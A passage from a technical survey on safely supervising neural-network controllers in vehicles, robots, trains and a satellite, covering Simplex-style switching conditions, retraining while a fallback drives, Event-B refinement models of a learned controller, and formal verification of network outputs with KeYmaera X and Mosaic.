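Returning control to the learned controller whenever M holds is safe but not always sensible. It is safe because the proof above does not depend on which controller was driving before. The example below uses the same vehicle, starting 20 m from the wall, with a learned controller that always accelerates and a supervisor that uses M to decide both when to switch and when to switch back.

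| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance M requires (m) | Next in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 20.375 | fallback |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 8 | 14.375 | learned |
| 1.0 | 11.25 | 9 | 17.25 | fallback |
| 1.5 | 7.25 | 7 | 11.75 | fallback |
| 2.0 | 4.25 | 5 | 7.25 | fallback |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 | fallback |
| 3.0 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | learned |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.375 | fallback |
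| 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | fallback |

Control switches four times after the first check, and the vehicle stops exactly at the wall. The proof holds throughout, but braking lowers the speed and so shortens the distance M requires. A short burst of braking can therefore make M true again and let the learned controller repeat what it was doing.

A wider margin for returning control prevents this. If the supervisor returns control only when M would hold with 3*T* in place of *T*, the learned controller will keep control for at least three periods, whatever commands it issues. In the example, the vehicle would brake to a standstill, 7.5 m from the wall, before the learned controller regained control. The pendulum's separate thresholds of 1 and 0.1 have the same effect.

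The companion paper by Slagel and colleagues extends the PVS rule to such returns. The fallback gets its own monitoring condition N and must give up control when N fails. An additional premise requires that M holds whenever N fails. Their program also allows an earlier return at any check where M holds, so the safety proof covers that case and the extra margin remains an engineering choice.

Their second rule addresses whether control ever returns. It proves that the machine can regain M, provided the fallback can restore M from any state where M has failed. The vehicle at the wall does not meet this condition, because it is standing still, M requires another 0.375 m, and a fallback that can only brake cannot supply it. The rule also shows only that some run of the system regains M, not that every run does, which matters if the fallback has more than one possible action or the environment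 can interfere.

### Neural Simplex: retrain the network while the fallback drives

In the original Simplex designs, an untrusted controller that issued a dangerous command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues wanted control to return automatically, to a network that had improved in the meantime. While the fallback is in control, their network keeps computing commands, which are not sent to the machine. The system simulates one step of each command, adds a large penalty if the resulting state would be unrecoverable, and trains the network on these simulated steps.

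The paper gives two conditions for returning control to the learned controller. The first is that a simulation of the network and the machine together shows no switch for a number of steps. The second is that the state is at least a chosen distance from any state that would trigger a switch. The printed formula uses the largest distance to such a state, which must be a mistake for the smallest. Neither condition has to be exact, because the forward check still runs at every step, so an error in the simulation only leads to another switch to the fallback.

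Phan and colleagues' rover drives at up to 0.8 m/s among 12 fixed obstacles, and its fallback starts by braking to a stop. At full speed, the fallback takes over from the network if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, and it returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points, which gave about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network without its supervisor from 1,000 starting points.

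| Training updates with the fallback driving | Would have triggered a switch | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Dangerous commands became much rarer, though the network timed out more often for a while. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the gain was shown only for that course. Eight failures in 1,000 are also a good reason to keep the supervisor.

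The other main experiment, on a simulated artificial pancreas, has a very different recoverable set. Insulin can't be removed from a patient, so the fallback can only turn the pump off. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood sugar would stay above the danger level with no further insulin, which depends on the doses already given. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. That is a large improvement, but Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network.

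A supervisor that hides a network's errors from the training process can prevent the network from learning from them. On a simulated inverted pendulum, networks trained while a safe controller silently replaced their dangerous commands still issued such commands in all 1,000 tests, while networks penalized for the same mistakes issued none.

### Black-Box Simplex: check a plan instead of a controller

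All of this needs a verified fallback, and some machines don't have one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do without. Their supervisor always holds a stored sequence of commands that it has already checked, and which would keep the machine safe forever if the last command were repeated without end. At each step:

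1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback, which may be another neural network, extends that command into a full sequence ending somewhere safe.
3. The supervisor checks the sequence against a model of the machine, by simulation or by computing all reachable states.
4. If the check succeeds in time, the new sequence replaces the stored one. Otherwise the supervisor keeps the old one.
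5. The machine executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the supervisor removes it.

The safety proof is by induction over steps. The machine starts with a safe sequence, step 4 replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one, and removing the first command after executing it leaves a safe sequence for the next state. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of either controller. A supervisor that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues add a transparency theorem: the learned controller stays in control at every step if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback always finds a safe sequence where one exists, and the supervisor always accepts that sequence.

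Control returns as soon as a new proposal passes, without requiring a wider safety margin. In a test with 12 simulated robots crossing a circle, the supervisor rejected proposals 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and the closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

The guarantee depends on the check for "safe forever", and the check used for the robots has a gap. It requires that no two robots' straight paths cross after the last command. But if two robots travel on parallel paths one unit apart, with the faster one behind, they pass this check even though the distance between them falls below 1.7 when the faster one overtakes. This did no harm in an experiment where the fallback sends all the robots outwards from the centre, but the safety theorem doesn't cover this check.

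For a group of simulated F-16s, the check passes if the distance between every pair has been growing for several seconds while the aircraft fly nearly straight. This is sound for straight flight at constant speed, because two aircraft that have begun to separate under those conditions never approach each other again. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and so interfered much less with their routes.

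With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, and computing time starts to matter at this number. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a processor simulates 15 of them in turn, it can look ahead only about 7 seconds within the 2 seconds between decisions. If a check runs out of time, the stored sequence takes over, which is safe but takes control from the learned controller unnecessarily.

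### Enlarge the recoverable set

A recoverable set that is smaller than it could be causes the same loss on every trip. Computing the set exactly is usually impossible, and safe approximations leave out states from which the fallback would succeed. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that starts with a small proved set and extends it while the machine runs. When the learned controller's command would lead outside the set, the supervisor computes where the fallback would take the machine from there. If every path avoids the unsafe states and leads back into the set, the supervisor adds all the states on those paths, so it doesn't interfere next time. The enlarged set still contains no unsafe states and the fallback never leaves it, so the original proof still applies.

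If the fallback fails from the new state, the method searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that brings the machine back into the set. In a small example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8. The initial proof covers −1 to 2, and one extension raises the upper end to 4. At 6, the fallback would let the quantity exceed 8, so the method adds the patch "down, down". One more patch extends the set to 8.

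In a test on a simulated racing car, the initial set took about 20 minutes to compute, an extension took less than a second, and an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many extensions, and later laps needed about 40 each. The designer can make each extension cover a larger region around the new state, but larger regions are harder to prove safe. Over 7.5 laps, the smallest regions led to 2,945 extensions and 123 interventions by the fallback, and the largest led to 803 extensions and 268 interventions. An extension can take up to a second, which is too long for most control loops, so a real vehicle would let the fallback drive while the proof runs and use the result later. The model also lets the car change speed instantly, so it leaves out braking distance, which was the whole difficulty in the wall example.

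Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for fewer interventions. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, they let a car violate a proved long-term condition about reaching the next waypoint, as long as a short-term prediction shows no collision. This prediction can't replace a recoverable set. For a car moving at 10 m/s, 13 m from a wall, a one-second forecast shows no collision even at full acceleration, but by the end of that second the car is 2 m from the wall and needs 18 m to stop.

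A machine can also have several fallbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses two for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and often recovers faster. The learned controller may act as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the supervisor may change only to a fallback with a shorter guaranteed recovery time, so it can't alternate between them. It returns control to the learned controller once the robot is well inside a region around the path where the fallback provably converges.

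In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, one step wasn't enough in any configuration. With 10 steps, each fallback kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but the pair violated it three times, when the supervisor switched directly to the faster fallback. Only 15 steps kept the robot within the limit in every configuration. Combining fallbacks enlarges the recoverable set in theory, but each switch between them adds a point where the real robot can deviate from the equations. The proof doesn't give the number 15. Jäger and colleagues found it by experiment, and they propose adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the equations so that a future proof could derive it.

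### Put the switching condition into Event-B

The supervisors of the earlier sections are Event-B models, and the proof about the wall uses differential equations. Plain Event-B can hold the result if each control period becomes one event. With M(*x*, *v*) for the switching condition:

```
Drive  =  any xn, vn
          where M(x, v) ∧ 0 ≤ vn ∧ vn ≤ v + AT
                ∧ x ≤ xn ∧ xn ≤ x + vT + AT²/2
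          then x := xn, v := vn end

Brake  =  any xn, vn
          where ¬M(x, v) ∧ 0 ≤ vn ∧ x ≤ xn
                ∧ xn + vn²/(2B) ≤ x + v²/(2B)
          then x := xn, v := vn end
```

The invariant is R. For `Drive`, the bounds on `xn` and `vn` turn R into M, and for `Brake`, the last line of the guard gives R directly. One of the two events can always occur because the vehicle could at least stop where it is. The events permit some impossible motions, such as stopping instantly, but the safety proof remains valid as long as they include every possible motion.

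The model describes only the end of each period, which is enough here because a vehicle that can't reverse is never further forward during a period than at its end. But a drone with a minimum altitude could dip below it and climb back between two events without the model showing it. Event-B's built-in numbers are integers, so the modeller has to choose small units and round every quantity in the cautious direction, or add real numbers through Rodin's Theory plug-in.

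The bigger weakness is that the guards contain solutions to the physical equations, not the equations themselves. Someone has to solve the equations outside Rodin, and if they make a mistake, the proof won't apply to the real vehicle. Two extensions of Event-B include the equations in the model. Richard Banach and colleagues defined Hybrid Event-B, a larger language in which ordinary instantaneous events alternate with "pliant" events that last for an interval of time and can follow a differential equation. Guillaume Dupont, Yamine Aït-Ameur and colleagues instead kept the existing language and used the Theory plug-in to define real numbers, functions of time and differential equations. In their models, the state of the physical system is a function of time, and an event extends that function over another interval so that it satisfies the equation. Proving the event feasible then means showing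 that the equation has a solution over that interval, which can take substantial mathematical work.

For a supervisor with many modes and simple physics, it is practical to prove the physics in a tool with rules for differential equations, such as PVS with NASA's add-on, and enter the result as an axiom in an Event-B context. Rodin accepts the axiom without proof, so a reviewer has to check by hand that *A*, *B* and *T* have the same meaning and units in both tools.

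## Represent the learned controller in the Event-B model

The vehicle model's `Drive` event stands for a learned controller, although no network appears in it. Its parameters may take any values that the vehicle could reach in one control period. With *s* for the state and *U(s)* for the commands that the model permits in that state, the general form is:

```
Learned  =  any u where ctrl = LEARNED ∧ u ∈ U(s)
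            then command := u end
```

The obligations for this event must hold for every *u* in the set, so the proof treats the network as an opponent that picks the worst permitted command each time. A real network computes one particular command, *f(s)*. Replacing the free choice by `u = f(s)` is a refinement, and guard strengthening then needs a single fact about the network:

```
I(s),  ctrl = LEARNED,  u = f(s)   ⊢   u ∈ U(s)
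```

Retraining the network replaces *f*, so the same obligation must be proved for the new *f*, but every other proof still holds. The model also stays the same if the network has memory or chooses at random, because the event can choose differently each time it occurs. If *U(s)* contains everything the actuators can execute, the obligation is trivial and can be proved without analyzing the network.

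The alternative is to reason about one trained network. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, by Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, includes fully trained networks in models of robot software. In a related thesis, Attala replaces the conventional controller of a Segway robot with a network and proves that the new system never deviates from the old one by more than a constant. This result is tighter, but it concerns particular weights, and retraining changes them.

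Covering every network reduces performance. At 10 m/s, the vehicle from the wall example must stay at least 20.4 m away if the network may command an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the network were limited to 1 m/s², 18.9 m would be enough. A narrower set *U(s)* lets the learned controller keep control longer, but it takes more work to ensure that the network's outputs stay within that set.

### A car that pulls over

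The automated-driving study by Kobayashi and colleagues uses this technique in a Simplex architecture. It builds on responsibility-sensitive safety, a method that pairs each traffic situation with a condition on the current state and a manoeuvre that keeps the condition true. A later, goal-aware version also requires the car to reach its destination, because a car that only keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead can get stuck in the wrong lane.

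In the study's scenario, a car in lane 1 must stop at a marked place on the shoulder, which is lane 3. One vehicle is ahead of it in lane 1, and two more are in lane 2. The car adjusts its speed to fit between those two, changes to lane 2, changes to lane 3, and stops. Starting from the last of these four stages, the goal-aware method calculates what must be true for the stage to succeed and adds that condition to the previous stage's goal. It then does the same for each earlier stage.

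Kobayashi and colleagues present Event-B models of the last two stages and describe how to handle the others. For the final stop, let *b* be comfortable braking, *A* the greatest acceleration, and φ(*x*, *v*) the condition `target − x ≥ v²/(2b)`. Time is counted in control cycles. The first of three machines describes the whole controller without dividing it into parts. Its only event besides initialisation, in simplified notation, is:

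```
run  =  any xn, vn
        where 0 ≤ xn ≤ target                (position)
              0 ≤ vn ≤ vmax                  (speed)
              φ(xn, vn)                      (stopping)
              x ≤ xn ≤ x + v + A/2           (motion)
              v − bmax ≤ vn ≤ v + A          (motion)
        then x := xn, v := vn end
```

The conditions on position, speed and stopping are also the machine's invariants, so proving that they are preserved is trivial. The machine specifies only that the controller produces an acceptable result, not how it does so. The harder proof is that a pair of controllers with a supervisor refines `run`.

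The second machine introduces the parts. A variable `ctrl` records which controller is active, and four events cover the cases in which control stays where it is or changes hands. The central invariant is:

```
switching:   ctrl = LEARNED  ⇒  φ(x + v + A/2, v + A)
```

This is the condition M of the wall example, with a cycle as the unit of time.

The supervisor, however, uses a test that looks two cycles ahead:

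```
φ(x + 2v + 2A, v + 2A)
```

Kobayashi and colleagues derived this test by trying to prove that events which leave the learned controller active preserve `switching`. The test includes a second cycle because each event describes one cycle of driving and also determines which controller drives the next one, but its guard depends only on the state at the start of the first cycle.

Numbers from the wall example, with half-second cycles, show how a one-cycle test fails. At 10 m/s and 21 m from the target, the test passes, since it requires 20.375 m. After half a second of full acceleration the car is 15.75 m away at 11 m/s. It can still stop, but `switching` now requires 23.75 m and the learned controller is still active. The two-cycle test would have demanded 29 m at the outset. With it, the proof takes one line: `xn + vn + A/2` is at most `x + 2v + 2A`, and `vn + A` is at most `v + 2A`.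 (The printed version of the two-cycle integral omits a factor *t*. For exactly two cycles this makes no difference, but for any other number it would.)

The third machine adds the fallback's manoeuvre, which is to cruise at constant speed and then brake comfortably to a stop at the target. The cruising time is `(target − x)/v − v/(2b)`. At 10 m/s, 30 m from the target and braking at 4 m/s², the car cruises for 1.75 seconds and brakes for 2.5. In the fallback's events, equations for cruising and braking replace the guards on position, speed and stopping. Guard strengthening then requires a proof that the equations imply the replaced guards, so the behaviour that was only specified in the first machine is now proved to follow from the manoeuvre.

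The car can't chatter between controllers in this stage, even though the supervisor uses the same threshold to switch in both directions. Once the two-cycle test fails with the fallback driving, it keeps failing, because cruising shortens the distance at constant speed and braking leaves exactly the distance needed to stop, with none left for acceleration.

The proof shows that the car never overruns the target, but not that it reaches it. With the same numbers, the two-cycle test fails for a car standing less than 1.5 m short of the target. If the learned controller stops the car there, the fallback takes over at zero speed, and cruising at that speed never brings the car to the target. The formula for the cruising time also divides by the speed, which is zero here. The invariant that ties the fallback's position to its manoeuvre doesn't rule out this case because it exempts a stationary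 car.

### The lane change and the limits of the study

The model of the change to lane 3 uses the same three machines and adds a vehicle ahead at constant speed *v₂*. The car must keep a distance of at least `max(0, v²/(2b) − v₂²/(2bmax))`, which assumes that the car brakes comfortably and the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop. A counter represents sideways movement instead of a second coordinate, and the lane change ends after a fixed number of cycles. The stopping condition φ is also an invariant of this stage, so it holds when the final stage begins.

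The safety argument for the fallback is that the car is no faster than the vehicle ahead, as the stage's safety condition requires, and never accelerates, so the distance between them can only grow. One printed formula needs correcting before reuse because it moves the vehicle ahead by the integral of *v₂t* over a cycle. This is half the distance the vehicle covers, so the gap in the model could shrink.

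Kobayashi and colleagues give no count of proof obligations, but report that they had to discharge all of them by hand because real numbers require an extension of the Event-B language that Rodin's automatic provers handle poorly. The more recent *Event-B Agent* (2026), a system in which a language model writes and repairs Event-B models, discharged 97.86 per cent of the obligations across 27 systems that averaged 182 obligations each. Anyone hoping for that rate on a vehicle model would first need to test the system on obligations about real numbers, since those made manual proof necessary here.

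In the study, the other vehicles never change speed. The models also leave out sensor error, which Kobayashi and colleagues suggest handling with safety margins. They chose not to share abstract machines between stages because each stage has its own safety properties. Only the order of refinement carries over to a new scenario, which needs its own models and proofs.

### Which guards are assumptions

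The study describes its learned controller as arbitrary, provided that it satisfies the guard of `run`. Read literally, this requirement would assume what the proof is meant to show, because the guard includes the stopping condition. The printed event for switching away from the learned controller avoids this circularity by omitting the stopping condition, which the proof derives from `switching` instead. But the event keeps the guard's other conditions, including `0 ≤ vn ≤ vmax`.

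No proof obligation shows that the network obeys the speed limit. A guard prevents any event with a speed above *vmax*, so the model contains no run in which the network exceeds the limit, though a real network could. For the fallback, the third machine replaced such a guard with equations and a proof. The learned controller has no equations, so its guards remain in the last refinement as assumptions about the world.

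This asymmetry gives a procedure for finding them.

1. Take the most detailed machine and write out the complete guard of every event in which the learned controller acts, including guards inherited from more abstract machines.
2. Set aside the guards that mention only the supervisor's own decisions, such as which controller is active. The supervisor's code enforces those.
3. Delete each remaining guard from the learned controller's event and try the guard-strengthening proof again. If it succeeds, the guard was redundant and can stay out.
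4. Assign each guard that is left to a limiter, a physical bound or a check, and name the evidence.
5. Model what happens when a check rejects a command, or when no command arrives.

A limiter is trusted code that alters a command before it reaches the actuator. A physical bound is a limit of the machine itself, such as a motor's maximum torque. A check accepts or rejects a proposal as a whole. The procedure gives the following result for the final stop.

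| Guard on the learned controller's event | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| the learned controller is active and the two-cycle test has a given result | the supervisor's code |
| `0 ≤ xn ≤ target` | a proof from `switching` and the motion guards |
| `0 ≤ vn ≤ vmax` | a limiter |
| `x ≤ xn`, no reversing | a limiter that locks out reverse gear |
| acceleration at most *A* | a physical bound or a limiter |
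| deceleration at most *bmax* | a physical bound |

The acceleration guard matters more for safety than the speed-limit guard. If the network makes the car exceed the speed limit, the car can still stop, because the two-cycle test uses the actual speed. But if the car accelerates faster than *A*, it may overrun the target. *A* therefore has to bound the car's actual acceleration even in the worst conditions, including downhill, where a 5 per cent slope adds about 0.5 m/s² to the motor's acceleration.

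The speed limit could instead go into the switching condition, so that the learned controller drives only while two more cycles of full acceleration would keep the car legal. With half-second cycles and an acceleration of 2 m/s², it would lose control at any speed within 2 m/s of the limit. The fallback would then cruise at that speed and keep control for the rest of the stage. A limiter costs much less. If `raw` is the acceleration that the network requests and *T* is the length of a cycle in seconds, the limiter computes:

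```
cmd  =  max( −v/T,  min(raw, A, (vmax − v)/T) )
```

For any real number `raw`, the speed after the cycle, `v + cmd × T`, lies between 0 and *vmax*, so the event for the network needs no guard on its output. The remaining assumption is that the car accelerates no harder than the limiter commands, which engineers can test without the network. But software can produce a value called "not a number", which Event-B's real numbers don't include and which some implementations of `min` and `max` pass through. The limiter should reject it explicitly.

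Outputs that are too complicated to clip can be checked instead. In Lecomte (2025), *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, a network proposes the path of a railway track from images, and a formally developed controller verifies that the path satisfies physical and geometric constraints. The railway-safety company CLEARSY describes the same principle in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), where the rules include the track's gauge, its curvature and that its rails are parallel. Safety then depends only on the checking controller. A path can satisfy every such rule and still not be where the rails are, so the list of rules needs as much scrutiny as the proof that the controller applies them.

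A railway experiment in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach et al., 2024) shows the harm an unenforced assumption can do. It started from a model of an autonomous shunting train in the B method, Event-B's predecessor. The researchers had verified the train's steering on the assumption that the train perceives signals perfectly. The model's events represent correct and incorrect detection results. In 500 simulated runs of each design, the output of a real image-recognition network determined which of these events occurred.

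| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | Estimated distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 6.4 |
| shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The shield uses known signal locations to ignore detections anywhere else, and stops the train if an expected signal goes undetected. The checker uses conventional image processing to reject detections it can't confirm. Without the shield or the checker, the network falsely detected so many stop signals that the train was safe but useless, because it halted almost immediately.

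Adding the checker to the shield made the results worse. Gruteser and colleagues traced the cause to real stop signals that the checker rejected. If a signal first gave permission and then changed to stop, the shield no longer applied, and a wrongly rejected detection let the train run past the signal. When they exempted stop signals from the checker, the safe share rose to 80.4 per cent. An Event-B model that doesn't represent rejection as an event can't reveal this kind of fault.

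### What exists in Event-B

The pull-over models have a learned controller and two control modes, while the satellite has layers of degraded modes and no neural network. Five literature searches in October 2026 found no published Event-B development that combines layered degraded modes with a neural component. Only one of the searches included terms for degraded modes, so such a development may well exist.

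The closest Event-B work found is a set of lecture slides by Troubitsyna (2022), *Dependability assurance of autonomous systems*, which outlines a model of a fleet of autonomous agents built in four refinements. The first adds a control loop for the whole fleet, the second adds the agents and the conditions for replanning, the third adds emerging hazards and mode changes, and the fourth adds a control loop inside each agent. This inner loop contains a "safety reflex" that responds to sudden hazards or mistakes in AI-based planning. The verified property is that agents don't collide. The AI component is a route planner above the reflex, and the slides don't present a neural controller as one of the modes.

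Two other formal approaches address the neural side directly, though neither is a layered mode logic. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) analyzes a neural controller for highway driving in a prover for hybrid programs. *Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) adds proof rules for the Simplex architecture to a logic for programs that contain differential equations.

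### Add a learned mode to the satellite

An invented extension of the satellite model shows how the two could fit together. The arguments below are hand arguments that have not been checked in Rodin.

In SCIENCE, the Unit Manager's local mode is NAV_INSTR, with fine pointing and the instrument working. Suppose a network can point the satellite more steadily than the conventional controller. Give the Unit Manager a further mode, NAV_LEARNED, directly above NAV_INSTR. Both use the same hardware in the same states, and the source of the reaction wheel's commands tells them apart. Let `Serve(m)` be the set of local modes that can serve global mode *m*:

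```
Serve(SCIENCE)  =  {NAV_INSTR, NAV_LEARNED}
Serve(m)        =  {need(m)}      for every other m
```

These sets don't overlap, and `need(SCIENCE)` is still NAV_INSTR, so the satellite always enters SCIENCE under conventional control. Membership replaces equality in three of the gluing invariants:

```
glue1:  u_next ∈ Serve(next)
glue2:  settled  ⇒  {u_last, u_prev, u_next} ⊆ Serve(next)
glue3:  error = u_err
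glue4:  u_settled  ∨  u_prev ∈ Serve(prev)
```

The new `glue2` is weaker than the old one. The Mode Manager can be settled in SCIENCE while the Unit Manager is moving between its two local modes.

The Unit Manager also needs a readable flag, `alarm`, which is true when the switching condition fails. It must be separate from `u_err`, because an error makes `Recovery` lower the global mode. When the Mode Manager is settled, has made its observation and has no error, one of these events occurs:

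| Event | Further guard | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| `Mode_Advance` | `m > next` | `ToMode(need(m))` |
| `Engage` | `u_settled`, `u_next = NAV_INSTR`, no alarm | `ToMode(NAV_LEARNED)` |
| `Fall_Back` | `u_next = NAV_LEARNED`, alarm | `ToMode(NAV_INSTR)` |
| `Stay` | not both `u_next = NAV_LEARNED` and alarm | none |

All four events refine the old `Mode_Advance`, and the last three leave the global target unchanged. The old event also covered staying in a mode, by calling `ToMode(need(next))`. In SCIENCE that call would now order NAV_INSTR and evict the network every time, so staying needs an event that makes no call. `Stay` also needs its guard, because without it the supervisor could respond to every alarm by doing nothing without violating an invariant.

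For `Fall_Back`, the proof needs to know that the satellite is in SCIENCE. This follows from `glue1`, because NAV_LEARNED serves no other global mode. Then:

```
glue1:  u_next′ = NAV_INSTR ∈ Serve(SCIENCE)
glue2:  u_last is unchanged, u_prev′ = NAV_LEARNED, u_next′ = NAV_INSTR,
        and all three are in Serve(SCIENCE)
glue3:  neither error flag changes
glue4:  u_prev′ = NAV_LEARNED ∈ Serve(SCIENCE) = Serve(prev)
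```

The precondition of `ToMode` holds because NAV_INSTR is below NAV_LEARNED, so the two modes need an order. If they were unordered, like NAV_EARTH and NAV_SUN, the call would be legal only from a settled state, and the model would permit no response to an alarm raised while the network was still being engaged.

A lost sensor still sets `u_err`, so `Recovery` chooses a lower global mode. Its call to `ToMode(need(m))` is legal because `need(m)` is below both NAV_INSTR and NAV_LEARNED. This global mode change can overlap with a local fallback, as in this run, where the star tracker fails without a spare during the fallback.

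| What has happened | `last`, `prev`, `next` | `u_last`, `u_prev`, `u_next` |
|---|---|---|
| The network points the satellite | SCIENCE, SCIENCE, SCIENCE | NAV_LEARNED, NAV_LEARNED, NAV_LEARNED |
| Alarm, `Fall_Back` | SCIENCE, SCIENCE, SCIENCE | NAV_LEARNED, NAV_LEARNED, NAV_INSTR |
| Star tracker lost, `Recovery` to SAFE | SCIENCE, SCIENCE, SAFE | NAV_LEARNED, NAV_INSTR, `need(SAFE)` |
| The units arrive | SCIENCE, SCIENCE, SAFE | `need(SAFE)` three times |
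| `Arrive` | SAFE, SAFE, SAFE | `need(SAFE)` three times |

In the third row, the last local mode reached is still NAV_LEARNED. The gluing invariants don't determine who commands the reaction wheel at that moment, and it could be the network that caused the alarm. The model needs an invariant that holds during changes too:

```
source = NETWORK  ⇒  u_next = NAV_LEARNED
```

To preserve it, `ToMode` must transfer control to the conventional controller in the same step that it records any other target. This is realistic only if the conventional controller computes a command in every cycle, as the pendulum's fallback does. The entry condition of NAV_LEARNED should therefore require the conventional controller to be ready, and losing that readiness counts as an error that lowers the global mode.

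The links to the hardware need a similar repair, because they promise nothing while the Unit Manager is unsettled. Since both local modes require the same unit states, one can add, for each unit *k*:

```
{u_last, u_prev, u_next} ⊆ Serve(SCIENCE) ∧ u_err = FALSE
   ⇒  state_k ∈ Need_k(NAV_INSTR)
```

With this invariant, the instrument keeps its working configuration during a local fallback, which justifies leaving the global mode at SCIENCE. The invariant does not establish that the pointing stays steady enough during the switch between controllers, which depends on the physical dynamics.

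`Engage` and `Fall_Back` can alternate forever without lowering the global target, so the earlier limit on recoveries doesn't count them. Limiting the number of `Engage` events with a counter like `tries` stops the loop. Ground operators can also no longer tell from a report of SCIENCE which controller is pointing the satellite, so the telemetry should include the local mode.

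## Prove properties of the neural network itself

The proofs so far treat the network as a black box that may issue any command the actuators allow, which reduces performance. In the wall example, when the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and is 20 m from the wall, the switching condition M fails by less than half a metre. The fallback therefore takes over, although the vehicle would stay recoverable under any acceleration up to 1.7 m/s². A supervisor can avoid part of this loss by testing each command instead of the state, as Neural Simplex does. If it still overrules the network too often, the problem is in the network, and the engineer needs to know in which states it occurs.

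Some designs have no fallback. An engineer may have proved which commands are safe but still lack a simple verified program that picks one in time. The methods in this section don't help in states where no command is safe. Other designs need a guarantee about the network's outputs themselves, for example when a network advises a pilot with no supervisor between them.

### Turn a safety proof into a question about the network

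*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a proof that doesn't refer to the network. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for hybrid programs, and KeYmaera X is its theorem prover. The wall example shows the steps, though it isn't from the paper.

First, write a control envelope, which is a program that may choose any command from a set that depends on the state:

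```
( choose any a with P(x, v, a) ;
  drive with acceleration a for at most T seconds )*
```

A suitable P for the vehicle is:

```
P:   −B ≤ a ≤ A, and either
       v + aT ≥ 0   and   x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) ≤ W
     or
       v + aT < 0   and   x + v²/(−2a) ≤ W
```

The upper case is M with the actual acceleration *a* in place of the worst-case one. The lower case covers a vehicle that stops before the period ends. With the earlier values of *A*, *B* and *T*, P permits every command that brakes at 3.6 m/s² or harder when the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and is 13 m from the wall.

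The next step is to prove in KeYmaera X that the envelope is safe. The loop invariant is R, and the argument is the same as for the wall. The invariant holds after every round of the loop, so the guarantee has no time limit.

Then obtain a formula that a network verifier can use. A realistic envelope has branches and tests, and a technique called ModelPlex derives from it a formula that relates the measured state to the new command, with no programs or differential equations left in it. Here that formula is P. With *g* for the network, the query is:

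```
R(x, v)  ∧  ¬P(x, v, g(x, v))
```

The verifier searches for a recoverable state in which the network issues a command outside the envelope. If the verifier is sound and shows that no such state exists for any input in range, the network's commands always stay inside the envelope. The envelope then allows every run of the vehicle under the network, so the safety proof also applies to those runs.

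In Event-B, this query is the negation of the guard-strengthening obligation for replacing a free choice by `u = f(s)`, where P is the permitted set *U(s)*. A user could answer the query outside Rodin and enter the result as an axiom, taking the same care with units and constants as for the physics.

Forbidding more commands doesn't make this check easier to pass. If P permitted no command in some recoverable state, every network would fail there. But a query over too few states can have no solution only because it omits the states where the network violates P. A reviewer should check that R includes every starting state and that the machine cannot leave the input ranges the verifier covered.

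### Deal with the polynomials

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the query contains polynomials. Standard network verifiers work on networks of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the larger of its weighted input and zero. These verifiers accept only linear constraints. To handle the polynomials, Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, on top of an existing verifier.

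Suppose the verifier has to rule out states in which the distance to the wall is less than *v*²/8, the braking distance for *B* = 4. On speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, the straight line 1.25*v* is never below this curve, so ruling out distances less than 1.25*v* is sound but too strict. At 5 m/s, the vehicle needs 3.125 m to stop but the line gives 6.25 m, so a vehicle 4 m from the wall would count as unsafe. Using two straight pieces that meet at 5 m/s reduces the largest error from 3.125 m to about 0.8 m, though some false alarms can remain with any number of pieces.

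Mosaic proceeds as follows.

1. It encloses each curve between straight pieces, once for the whole input range.
2. It divides the inputs into tiles and collects all the unsafe outputs for each tile, so that the verifier explores each tile only once.
3. The existing verifier checks each tile against the linear constraints.
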